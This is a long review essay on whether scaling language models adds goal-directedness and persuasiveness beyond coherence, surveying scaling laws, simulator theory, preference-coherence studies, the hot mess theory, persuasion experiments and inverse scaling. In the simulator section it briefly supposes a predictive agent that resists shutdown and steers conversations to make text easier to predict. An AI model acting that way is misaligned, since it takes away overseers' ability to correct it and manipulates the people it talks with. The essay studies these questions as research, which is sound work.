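# Whether larger language models are more goal-directed and more persuasive, or only more coherent

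## What size, coherence, goal-directedness and persuasion mean here

A large language model is a computer program that developers have adjusted, using a very large collection of writing, until it is good at predicting what text comes next. People use it to answer questions, write essays, fix software or argue a political case. Developers have made these models much bigger over the years, and their writing has become more fluent. It is less clear whether size brings anything beyond fluency. A bigger model might also be better able to plan, keep to a task, hold stable aims and change people's minds, or those abilities might come from later training and from how people use the model. The answer depends largely on what "bigger", "coherent", "goal-directed" and "persuasive" mean, because researchers use most of these words in more than one sense.

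### Prediction, parameters and loss

Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before a language model processes it. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example "This is preposterous!", which might become six tokens, three of them fragments of the last word. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token. To write, the software picks a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The pick is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

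The parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in this calculation. In training, the model computes its probabilities for a passage of real text, and an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. "Size" here means the number of parameters. Some researchers leave out of this count the table that turns tokens into numbers, because it takes up a large share of a very small model. "Mixture-of-experts" models use only part of their parameters for any one token, so their total is a poor guide to how much calculation they do.

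Researchers score prediction by its loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls with size along a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Loss falls smoothly but very slowly as models grow. Each doubling of size multiplies it by about 0.95, whatever the starting size, provided the model has enough text to learn from. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) restates this relationship in terms of accuracy, defined as one divided by loss: the number of parameters needed grows as roughly the thirteenth power of accuracy. Halving the loss through size alone would then take about eight thousand times as many parameters.

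The condition about having enough text turned out to matter a great deal. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and for D, the number of training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

No model's loss can fall below E, because real text is never wholly predictable. If N grows while D stays fixed, the size term shrinks towards zero but the data term doesn't change, so extra parameters eventually bring almost no improvement. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and training text should grow in equal proportion, and that developers had been making models too large for the text they gave them. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same computing budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had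 a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

The rule of thumb from that work is about 20 tokens per parameter. Others have replicated the finding of equal growth, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), although one group found that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local fits to data, with slopes that can differ between training regimes, rather than as a universal theorem. Developers also deliberately train some models far beyond the ratio because a small model is cheap to run afterwards, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

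Effective compute puts size and text into one figure. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that training takes about six arithmetical operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections, so the total is roughly 6 × N × D. A model with half a billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens comes to 7.2 × 10^21 operations. By the same sum Llama 3 8B took almost as much compute as Qwen1.5-32B, a model from Alibaba with four times its parameters, so a ranking by compute and a ranking by size can come apart. (Some writers, Forethought among them, also count improvements in algorithms as effective compute. The term has the narrower sense here.)

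It is harder to say how a lower loss changes behaviour. *How scaling changes model behavior*, from the newsletter Interconnects, compares a long answer to a factory line with a thousand steps. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the whole line succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.99% per step it succeeds 90% of the time. A tiny gain in prediction could therefore look like a new ability. The comparison assumes that errors are independent and that one error ruins the result, but either assumption may not hold for text. According to Interconnects, there is no good reason to tie scaling laws to agents, whose success also depends on the systems built around the model. The laws predict loss averaged over all kinds of text and contain no term for planning or persuasion.

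### From base model to agent

A base model is a model that has had only this training in next-token prediction, known as pre-training. It continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or just as easily with more questions, since both occur in the documents it learned from.

Post-training is the further training that makes such a model useful. One method, supervised fine-tuning, keeps the same prediction task but uses chosen examples, such as instructions followed by good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a scoring rule rates them, and the training algorithm makes highly rated attempts more probable. For chat assistants, the score is often a prediction of which response people would prefer. It can also reflect whether an answer is correct or a program runs.

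Developers produce reasoning models mostly by reinforcement learning of this kind. These models write out their working at length before they answer, and they tend to do better when allowed to write more. An agent is a model that acts through tools in a loop. The model issues a command, software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model issues the next command. An agent that repairs software might open a file, change a line, run the tests and read the error message before trying again. The same model can be used in a chat window or in such a loop, so whether it is an agent depends partly on how people use it.

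Some researchers think that reinforcement learning changes the kind of system a model is. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, write that before this stage language models are dynamical systems and not optimizers, meaning that they move from one state of the text to the next under a learned rule and have not yet been trained to pick actions that raise a score. That seems right as a description of the training, but we can conclude less from it about behaviour, because a model that predicts the writing of people with goals will reproduce some goal-directed behaviour.

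### Three things that go by the name of coherence

Textual coherence is coherence in the ordinary sense, meaning that a text's sentences are grammatical, keep to the subject and do not contradict one another. A reader can judge it from a single piece of writing.

Preference coherence is a property of many choices taken together. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) show a model two outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and require it to choose by replying only "A" or "B". They repeat this over many pairs and swap the order of the options, in case the model favours whichever comes first. Preferences are coherent if they are complete and transitive. Complete means that the model ranks one of any two outcomes above the other or ranks them equally. Transitive means that if it ranks x above y and y above z, it also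 ranks x above z. When both conditions hold, every outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that preferred outcomes always have higher numbers. No such numbers exist if the preferences form a cycle, in which the model also ranks z above x. Real choices are noisy, so Mazeika and colleagues record how often a model picks each option and measure how well a single set of utilities fits those frequencies.

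Consistency between attempts concerns a model's answers to the same question asked many times. Hägele and colleagues typically take at least 30 samples per question and split the error using the formula error = bias² + variance. Bias is the distance between the model's typical answer and the right one, and variance is how much individual answers differ from the typical one. Error-incoherence is variance as a share of total error. A model that picks the same wrong option every time scores 0, while one that is usually right and whose occasional mistakes vary scores close to 1. Because the measure is a share, a model can make fewer mistakes overall and still become more error-incoherent if training removes its repeated mistakes faster than its random ones. The measure also needs a right answer, or at least a target, because bias can't be defined without one.

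Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the company Anthropic, offers an example of textual coherence on its own. It writes fluent English. Yet when Hägele and colleagues put the same question about disconnection to it repeatedly, it responded differently in nearly every sample. On that question the attempts did not agree, and nobody could have read a settled preference out of them. (One question does not show how its choices would fit together across hundreds of others.)

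A model can also be consistent between attempts without having coherent preferences, or the reverse. It might choose x over y, y over z and z over x on every attempt, so its choices are perfectly consistent but give no ranking of the three. Another model might choose x over y only seven times in ten, yet on average still follow one clear ranking of all outcomes. A finding that larger models are "more coherent" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these properties the researchers measured.

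### Ability and the tendency to use it

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", which is different from having those capabilities. Suppose an agent must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, with a noisy measuring tool. It may be able to estimate a block's height by measuring several times and averaging. If it measures each block once and starts to build, it has not used that ability. An agent that measures badly but does everything it can is fully goal-directed on this definition, even if its tower is not the tallest.

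Success at a task is therefore weak evidence of goal-directedness, since it mostly shows ability. Failure is also hard to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that has a goal may still fail consistently because the task is beyond its ability. This is a particular problem when comparing models of different sizes, because larger models usually have more ability, and success rates rise with ability even if goal-directedness does not. Formal measures try to correct for this by comparing what an agent achieves with what its abilities would allow.

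The definition concerns goals that a user or developer gives the model. Whether a model has lasting aims of its own is a separate question, and the work on preference coherence is more relevant to it. A model could pursue every assigned task to the limit of its ability without having stable preferences beyond those tasks, while another could rank outcomes very consistently when asked but never act on the ranking.

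### How a persuasion experiment works

No test on a model alone can show that it persuades, because persuasion is a change in people. Researchers therefore run randomized experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, assigned American adults at random to read a message by a language model, to read one by a human, or to read nothing. Everyone then rated their agreement with a policy position. If average agreement is 56 on a 100-point scale among those who read a model's message and 50 in the control group that read nothing, the persuasive effect is 6 percentage points. (These figures are invented.)

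The control group shows what participants would have thought without the message. Researchers need it to separate the message's effect from opinions participants already held and from changes caused only by answering the question twice. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the message is the only systematic difference between them.

The effect of a conversation is measured in the same way. In the experiments that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, British adults exchanged between two and ten turns with a model, and the effect was the difference between their average opinion afterwards and that of people who had no persuasive conversation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used a control group that talked with an AI about a neutral topic, so the measured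 effect could not come from chatting with an AI alone. It also counted signatures on a real petition, because people may report a new opinion without acting on it.

Dropouts can bias the results of any such design. If people who dislike the argument leave halfway, those who remain will look more persuaded than the group as a whole. In the 2025 conversation experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, and the researchers checked their results by filling in each missing answer with the opinion that person had held at the start. An average shift of six points may also mean either that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a long way. In all these designs the researchers instruct the model to persuade, so the results measure an ability and cannot show whether a model would try to change anyone's mind unprompted.

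### Why open model families are the best test of size

Isolating the effect of size would require models that differ only in size. The closest approximation is a family of open models, whose developers publish the weights. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built one for this purpose, with eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All were trained on the same text in the same order, so differences between them cannot come from different training text. But they also differ in total compute, which rises with size, and in training tokens per parameter. Each was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is over 4,000 per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest.

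Persuasion experiments need more than a base model, which will not reliably follow instructions. In both of their studies, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave identical post-training to open base models of many sizes. Developers of closed models such as GPT-4 disclose neither the models' size nor their post-training. The 2024 study had to assume 300 billion parameters for GPT-4 and for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as a cautious lower bound, though unconfirmed reports put both above a trillion. When one closed model is more persuasive than another, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the cause is size or training.

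Newer models are now routinely smaller than older ones, but "bigger" and "newer" are still easy to confuse because for years the newest model was often also the biggest. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes small models that learned from larger ones in the same family, a method called distillation. On Arena-Hard, a test of responses to difficult requests, the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 36.9, against 23.7 for a model from the previous generation with 3.1 billion. Because the two models differ in generation as well as size, their scores are not evidence that smaller models are better.

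## The main answers and the arguments for them

Researchers broadly agree that larger models predict text better, but disagree about what follows. Some think better prediction only makes a model a better imitator, and that any goals come from later training or from the prompt, the text a user gives the model to continue or answer. Others think that predicting people well requires modelling what they want, so a large enough predictor will acquire plans and preferences. A third view is that more intelligent systems behave less consistently, which would make it harder to describe a very capable model by a single goal.

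### Size improves imitation, and goals come from elsewhere

*Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern both a person walking to a shop and a rock rolling down a hill, and they have no goal even though the person does. In the same way, one model can continue a list of dates, a story about a determined smuggler, or a quarrel between people with opposite aims. The essay calls the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. The characters can make plans, but they disappear when the scene changes, and the same model will just as readily write an accident that ruins those plans.

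The main argument for this view is based on how pre-training works. The model assigns probabilities to the next token of an existing text. Nobody picks a token from those probabilities and checks what it leads to, so pre-training can't reward the model for causing anything. janus uses this point to argue against the suggestion that a language model is an agent whose only goal is to predict text. Such an agent should try to make text easier to predict, perhaps by steering conversations towards repetitive language, and should resist being shut down. Pre-training gives a model no incentive to do either.

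The training text is also a poor record of any single goal. People rarely pursue their aims in the best way, and different writers want incompatible things. Many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, don't reflect anyone's aim. When several next tokens are possible, the loss rewards a model for spreading its probability across them, whereas an agent maximising some goal would pick the best option.

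The essay concludes from this that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, up to the limit of its own ability. It calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis. A larger model has a higher limit, so it can portray a better planner than a smaller one can, but it will still portray a bad planner if the text so far suggests one. So neither the model nor its characters "necessarily become more optimal agents as loss goes down". janus expects a good enough predictor to reproduce goal-directed behaviour of every kind, and denies only that the predictor must share the goals.

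On this account, a chatbot's steady aims come from post-training. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators*, following the blogger Nostalgebraist, describes ChatGPT as a simulator playing a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. Human raters rewarded answers that fit the character until the model simulated it by default.

*Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* challenges the claim that prediction never rewards influence, because a model's outputs can affect the training of its successors. Suppose a model finds a very good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation in conversations and repeat it in papers and blogs, and developers then train the next model on those texts. If the new model has the computation that produced the explanation, this training reinforces it. Over several rounds, even without reinforcement learning, training could favour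 computations that make what people write more like the computations' own outputs. This is a real exception, but it depends on how widely people repeat a model's output, and it could occur with a small popular model as well as with a large one. It therefore gives little reason to think that size itself creates goals.

Hägele and colleagues describe language models as dynamical systems and use a mathematical argument to separate goals from prediction. Among all dynamical systems, those that optimize one fixed objective form a set of measure zero. A line on a sheet of paper is such a set, because a point chosen at random on the sheet has zero probability of landing on it. As models grow and gain abilities, the range of possible states and actions expands, which they think makes it even harder to hold behaviour to one objective. They conclude that we should not expect AIs to act as optimizers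 "without considerable effort". They offer this argument as motivation and did not test it.

The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* replies with a rebuttal that its author took from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet training finds them. Developers do not pick systems at random, so the rarity of optimizers among all possible systems is very little evidence of what training will produce. I think this fully answers the measure-zero step.

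The critical essay grants that the remaining claim, about effort, may be trivially true. It adds that AI companies are already making a considerable effort to build systems that solve hard problems over long periods. One of the paper's authors responded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. The weaker claim still favours a separation between size and goals, since it implies that optimizers come from training effort. But it leaves open whether learning to predict purposeful writers is already a form of that effort.

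### Predicting people who have purposes

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) starts from the fact that people mostly write to achieve something. If a text begins by announcing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a model needs some guess about what else such an author believes to continue it plausibly, even though the belief that rutabagas are sentient is false and rare. Andreas claims that models sometimes infer partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations causally affect what the models write.

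Andreas illustrates both claims with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three equally large groups of authors. One group believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, whose group is not stated in the text. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author and 36% fitted only an author who believes everything, which is close to the original mixture. A simple classifier could identify the author's group from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. The network had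 learned to infer the author's group because that helped it predict the next proposition.

Language models trained on real text show parts of the same pattern. In one experiment that Andreas reviews, researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to encode whether the reviewer liked the product, and researchers could make the network write positive or negative reviews by setting that unit's value.

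Another of his examples concerns model size. TruthfulQA is a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, larger models answered incorrectly more often than smaller ones. About 38% of answers were truthful with the default prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The larger models may have been better at imitating common mistakes. If so, they had learned more about what people say without aiming more strongly to tell the truth, and much of their aim came from the prompt.

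Andreas's argument supports the claim that a model trained to predict text learns to model the purposes of the people who wrote it, which is compatible with the simulator view. A further argument is needed to show that the model has one stable set of aims rather than a representation of many people's aims. Andreas does not conclude that a language model is itself an agent. The encyclopedia network contradicts itself from one article to the next, so it has no single set of beliefs. He also does not claim that increasing a model's size would be enough to make it an agent. Standard planning algorithms can search through many branches for as long as they need, while the models he discusses do a fixed amount of calculation for each token. Writing out intermediate steps gives them more calculation but uses up space in the text they can process.

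Mazeika and colleagues ask whether models are "merely parroting opinions" or have value systems that shape their decisions. If a model only repeated scattered opinions from thousands of writers, its choices should be inconsistent. They report that models' choices fit a single ranking fairly well, and that the fit improves in larger models. They infer that values emerge with scale, "potentially leading to emergent goal-directed behavior", though a model can state a preference without acting on it.

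A defender of the simulator view can explain the same finding differently. A model that has learned to play one assistant will tend to answer like one person, and a larger model may play the part more consistently, so the consistency would belong to the character rather than to the underlying model. One reply is that this makes no practical difference, because a character that appears in nearly every conversation and can act through tools has the same effects whether or not the underlying model shares its aims. That is a good reason to take the preferences seriously, but it does not show that size produced them, since post-training may have selected the character.

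Another difficulty is how much larger models would need to be. In a draft from before today's reasoning models, nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, accepts that a perfect predictor of human writing would need a large share of human abilities, but argues that the abilities we care about might depend on a final small reduction in loss that no feasible model achieves. nost thought that scaling up mostly "de-noises" abilities already present in small models, making them more reliable and easier to bring out. On most of the tasks in its original paper, OpenAI's GPT-3 did about as well from examples in a prompt as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, did after extra training on each task.

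The draft also points out that when models of different sizes are compared by prompting, a larger model may score higher because it is better at the task or because it is better at guessing which task the tester has in mind. nost no longer fully endorsed every claim in the draft when publishing it. The forecast that larger models would not be "smart" in any way GPT-2 was not has not held up, but later models also received much more post-training, so we can't infer the effect of size alone from its failure.

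### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposes that agents tend to behave less consistently as they become more intelligent, which he calls the hot mess theory. Many fears about advanced AI assume instead that a more intelligent system will pursue a goal more single-mindedly. He doubts this because humans, apparently the most intelligent creatures on Earth, change their aims and undermine their own plans. He also observes that when language models misbehave, they rarely seem to be pursuing a rival goal. Their mistakes tend to depend on small details of the prompt and on chance.

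He argues more generally that acting only for one goal is a very tight constraint, which should be harder for a complex system to satisfy than for a simple one. He applies this to reinforcement learning as well, which in practice often uses data from earlier versions of a model and involves several models that change together, so there is usually no single fixed objective throughout. If he is right, even reinforcement learning, which is a source of goals on the simulator view, may not produce a model that consistently pursues one goal.

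To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew, all of whom had or were studying for a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One person both drew up a list and ranked intelligence, which probably explains why Hägele and colleagues give the number of participants as 15.)

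Sohl-Dickstein told the participants ranking intelligence to consider capability and to ignore, as far as possible, how effectively an entity used it. He described coherence to the others in three ways, as how well one fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being a "hot mess" of self-undermining behaviour. He did not tell participants his hypothesis, and he shuffled the list for each of them. Each participant ranked only one quality, so none could make the two rankings fit a personal theory of how intelligence and coherence relate.

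Within each category, the more intelligent one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. But at the same judged intelligence, machine learning models were ranked far less coherent than living creatures. Participants largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, which Sohl-Dickstein takes as a reason to be suspicious of what the coherence question measured.

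These rankings are evidence of an impression shared by a small group of similarly trained researchers. Anthropic's summary on its Alignment Science Blog describes smarter entities as "subjectively judged" to behave less coherently. Using separate groups cannot remove a stereotype that both groups hold, such as the idea that simple animals want simple things. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, and may only seem less so because we understand fewer of its actions. The survey also cannot isolate the effect of parameter count, because participants ranked well-known models by perceived intelligence, and those models could differ in design and training as well as size.

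Critics mostly attack what Sohl-Dickstein concludes about risk. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one reader takes the argument to imply that a powerful agent can't harm a weaker one unless it is also more coherent, and calls this "obviously wrong". *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* proposes asking how much influence a system has on its environment instead of how coherent it is. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* notes that Google is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, but is much more capable. The commenter argues that the total an agent can put towards a task may grow even while its parts fall further short of how well they could work together.

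Sohl-Dickstein's original post allows for systems that achieve more even as they become less coherent. He suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. To use invented figures, if total capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent fraction falls from 80% to 30%, effective capability rises from 8 to 30. The theory predicts that such systems will fail more often through erratic accidents than through steady pursuit of the wrong goal. He also accepts that the trend might reverse if sufficiently intelligent systems used their intelligence to make themselves more coherent, and he proposes watching for that reversal as a warning sign.

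### The parallel dispute about persuasion

There are also three main positions on persuasion. One is that size helps only until a model's writing is coherent and on topic. On this view, weak models lose readers by rambling or contradicting themselves, and once a model stops doing so, extra parameters add little. nost's general argument that growth makes existing abilities more reliable would fit this position, although the draft is not about persuasion.

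Another position is that persuasive effect keeps rising, but slowly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues refer to a "log scaling law" in the title of their 2024 study of written messages. A simple version is:

persuasive effect = a + b × log₁₀(N)

N is again the number of parameters, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Each tenfold increase in size adds b percentage points. If b were one point, growing from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters would add one point, and the next point would require another 90 billion parameters. Over a limited range of sizes, a rise this slow is hard to distinguish from a ceiling. The two positions differ most clearly in their predictions for models that all write coherently already.

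The remaining position is that large gains in persuasiveness come mainly from post-training. Next-token prediction scores how well a model matches a text, not how the text affects readers. A larger model may know more arguments and imitate persuasive writers better, but it also gets better at imitating unpersuasive ones. Post-training can reward the responses that people find convincing. The best counterargument is that post-training may only bring out what a model has already learned, in which case size would still limit the gains. nost makes a related point about further training in general: adjusting a small set of a model's parameters can give the benefits of adjusting all of them, perhaps because further training mainly makes existing patterns more prominent.

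### The facts that divide these answers

Evidence that larger models plan ahead would count against the view that they are only more fluent. It would not settle where their goals come from, because a simulator also predicts purposeful writing better if it can work out where the writer is heading. Preferences are better evidence on that question. If larger base models have more consistent preferences, training on prediction alone must produce some of that consistency. If consistency increases with size only after post-training, or if a new prompt easily replaces one set of preferences with another, the simulator view explains the results better.

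The hot mess theory predicts that as models grow and tasks get longer, repeated attempts will increasingly fail in different ways, even if there are fewer failures overall. We also need to know whether larger models use a greater share of their relevant abilities when given a goal, which success rates alone can't show.

The useful comparison for persuasion is between models of different sizes that already write coherently and have had the same post-training. If the larger ones are still more persuasive, persuasiveness keeps increasing with size after models become coherent. Comparing a small model trained to persuade with a much larger one without that training would then show how far training can make up for size.

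## Does size make text more coherent, and where does the gain level off?

The model size needed for coherent writing depends on the range of subjects and the length of the text. A model with a few million parameters can write a sensible children's story a few paragraphs long, but models thousands of times larger still produce contradictions in stories of several thousand words.

### Short stories from very small models

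GPT-2 small, with about 125 million parameters, rarely stays consistent for more than a few words. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether English is too hard for a model of that size or the training text covers too many subjects. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old usually knows. To vary the stories, they included in each request a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from about 1,500 basic words. They then trained models on these stories alone, with sizes ranging from about 1 million parameters to, by their count, roughly 80 million.

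To grade the models, the researchers wrote about 50 story openings, many of which stop mid-sentence. Each model completed every opening ten times, and GPT-4 marked the results out of ten as if a student had written them. The first four rows below show models with eight layers, or successive stages of calculation.

| Model | Grammar | Consistency with the opening | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, about 1 million parameters | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
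| TinyStories, about 2.5 million | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| TinyStories, about 8 million | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| TinyStories, about 28 million | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
| GPT-2 large, 774 million | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

Beyond 28 million parameters, grammar and consistency scores rose only slightly, to at most 8.62 and 9.34. Grammar levelled off before consistency did. Creativity scores stayed well below GPT-4's at every size.

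The number of layers mattered too. In one story opening, Alice and Jack meet a girl called Jane, who asks their names. A model with 33 million parameters in four layers had Alice introduce both of them correctly. One with 21 million parameters in a single layer had Jack reply that he was Jane, which is grammatical but confuses the speaker with the girl he is answering.

The comparison with GPT-2 large somewhat favors the small models, because the openings resemble the stories they trained on and GPT-4 was grading imitations of text it had helped write. Even so, the experiment shows that a model doesn't need hundreds of millions of parameters to write coherent English. The small models manage it because they have so little else to learn, and they can't write about much beyond what those stories cover. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with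 SimpleStories*, repeated the approach with 2 million new stories each in English and Japanese, and claim to have further reduced the number of parameters needed for grammatical text.

### General text in one open family

The Pythia models learned from a much broader collection of text, so they give a better idea of what general writing requires. Biderman and colleagues tested them on LAMBADA, in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. Accuracy was 19% at 70 million parameters, 52% at 410 million, 62% at 1.4 billion and 71% at 12 billion. Each doubling of size added about 13 percentage points up to 410 million parameters and about 4 points after that.

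Scores on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell which of two people or things a sentence refers to, start to rise at a larger model size. Guessing would score 50%. The Pythia models stayed at 53% or 54% up to 1 billion parameters, then climbed to 64% at 12 billion. So models can gain most of their fluency at sizes where they are still poor at keeping track of who did what.

Grammar tests usually present two nearly identical sentences, only one of them acceptable, and check which one the model finds more probable. On the 67,000 pairs in *BLiMP* (2019), the largest GPT-2 model did slightly worse than a smaller one, and the amount of training text seemed to best explain the differences between models. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a test of Quebec French, covered a wider range of sizes and found a clearer effect. It reports that accuracy rises with the logarithm of size in models of up to about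 72 billion parameters. Bloom-1b7, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored above 90% on 11 of the 20 grammatical phenomena but only 29% on another, so much of the remaining gain from size must come from harder constructions.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trains simple classifiers to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones using the internal states of 25 models. The classifiers succeeded on 13% of 67 grammar datasets for a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and on 94% for Qwen3-14B. Model size predicted the success rate better than anything else tested. A model may represent a distinction without using it when it writes, so this is only indirect evidence about text.

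Taken together, the scores suggest that a short piece of general prose gains most of its coherence by one or two billion parameters, and that larger models add accuracy on difficult sentences. This is a rough estimate, and better training lowers it. (The experiments on written persuasion include a more direct check, a score for whether short messages are legible and on topic, which comes up with their results.)

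### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Larger models do worse on some short tasks, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) presents 11 such tasks from a public contest. According to *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better* in Communications of the ACM, no entry won a top prize, because none showed convincingly that the failure would matter in the real world.

In one task, a model must repeat a famous quotation whose last word has been replaced, such as Shakespeare's "one man in his time plays many parts" with "pango" in place of "parts". In another, it is told to treat "5+15" as text, not a sum, and give the first digit. The right answer is 5, but a model that does the addition will answer 2. In both tasks a familiar pattern conflicts with the instruction, and larger models have learned the pattern better. McKenzie lists this preference for memorised sequences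 as one of four causes. The others are imitation of undesirable patterns in the training text, an easier task hidden inside the real one, and examples in the prompt that are correct but misleading.

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent inabilities?*, tested seven Pythia models on four of the contest's tasks at eight points during training. On the quotations and the redefined sums, the smaller models improved or held steady with more training, while the models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters got worse. The decline on quotations began sharply after about 32 billion tokens. In a regression, the interaction of model size and training tokens was significant on both tasks (p < 0.001). There was no significant effect on a task about judging bets, and the largest model improved late in training on questions containing a negation. Inverse scaling therefore depends partly on how much text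 a model has seen, and it doesn't affect every task of this kind.

Michaelov and Bergen also tested models on sentences such as "few squirrels gather nuts", and the larger models did worse with "few". Michaelov told Communications of the ACM that larger models learn the association between squirrels and nuts more strongly, and that it outweighs the rest of the sentence. He doesn't think they lose the meaning of "few". The resulting text would look coherent to anyone who had not read the start of the sentence carefully.

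Still larger models reversed some of these results. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran all 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which has 540 billion parameters. Performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. On several tasks, the largest model still did no better than the smallest. Adding a single worked example to the prompt stopped the decline on the four tasks where performance had kept falling. To explain the recoveries, they suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, medium-sized models can do only the distracting one, and the largest can ignore it, but they did not test this.

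Inverse scaling still occurs in newer model families. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems, 3.9% to 11.3% of each benchmark, on which larger Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models do worse than smaller ones. Selecting problems because larger models failed them exaggerates the effect, since some of those failures are due to chance. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats inverse scaling as an exception to the usual trend, which is consistent with these percentages.

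### Consistency in long stories

A text can read well sentence by sentence and still contradict itself, and the usual measures of prediction don't detect this. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) damaged passages of 100 to 400 words in nine ways, such as shuffling words or inserting contradictions. They compared the perplexity of these passages, which is the loss expressed on another scale, with that of harmless paraphrases. Shuffling words raised perplexity 47 standard deviations above the level for human text. Contradictions raised it by 1.1, less than the 1.4 for paraphrases. A lower average loss is therefore poor evidence that a model avoids contradicting itself.

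Liu and colleagues' own measure gives a language model each passage with a prompt about its coherence, then compares the model's internal states for machine-written and human text. With Gemma and Mistral models of 24 to 27 billion parameters, the measure detected all nine kinds of damage, but with some models of around 8 billion it missed the subtler ones. Larger models also did better on *BeDiscovER* (2025), a benchmark of how well models understand the structure of texts and dialogues. Models thus keep getting better at recognising coherence well past the size at which they can write short texts fluently. Writing long texts coherently is a different task, and the evidence on it is less consistent.

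In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models to write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words in response to 2,000 prompts. An automated checker based on OpenAI's o4-mini looked for contradictions, such as a box labelled 1983 whose contents a character remembers from the 1970s. The reasoning version of GPT-5 had the fewest, 0.11 per 10,000 words, compared with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true rates are higher, because the checker found only 55% of the 1,000 errors that Li and colleagues planted in other stories. Two professional novelists found fewer than one in five, so readers probably miss most contradictions of this kind.

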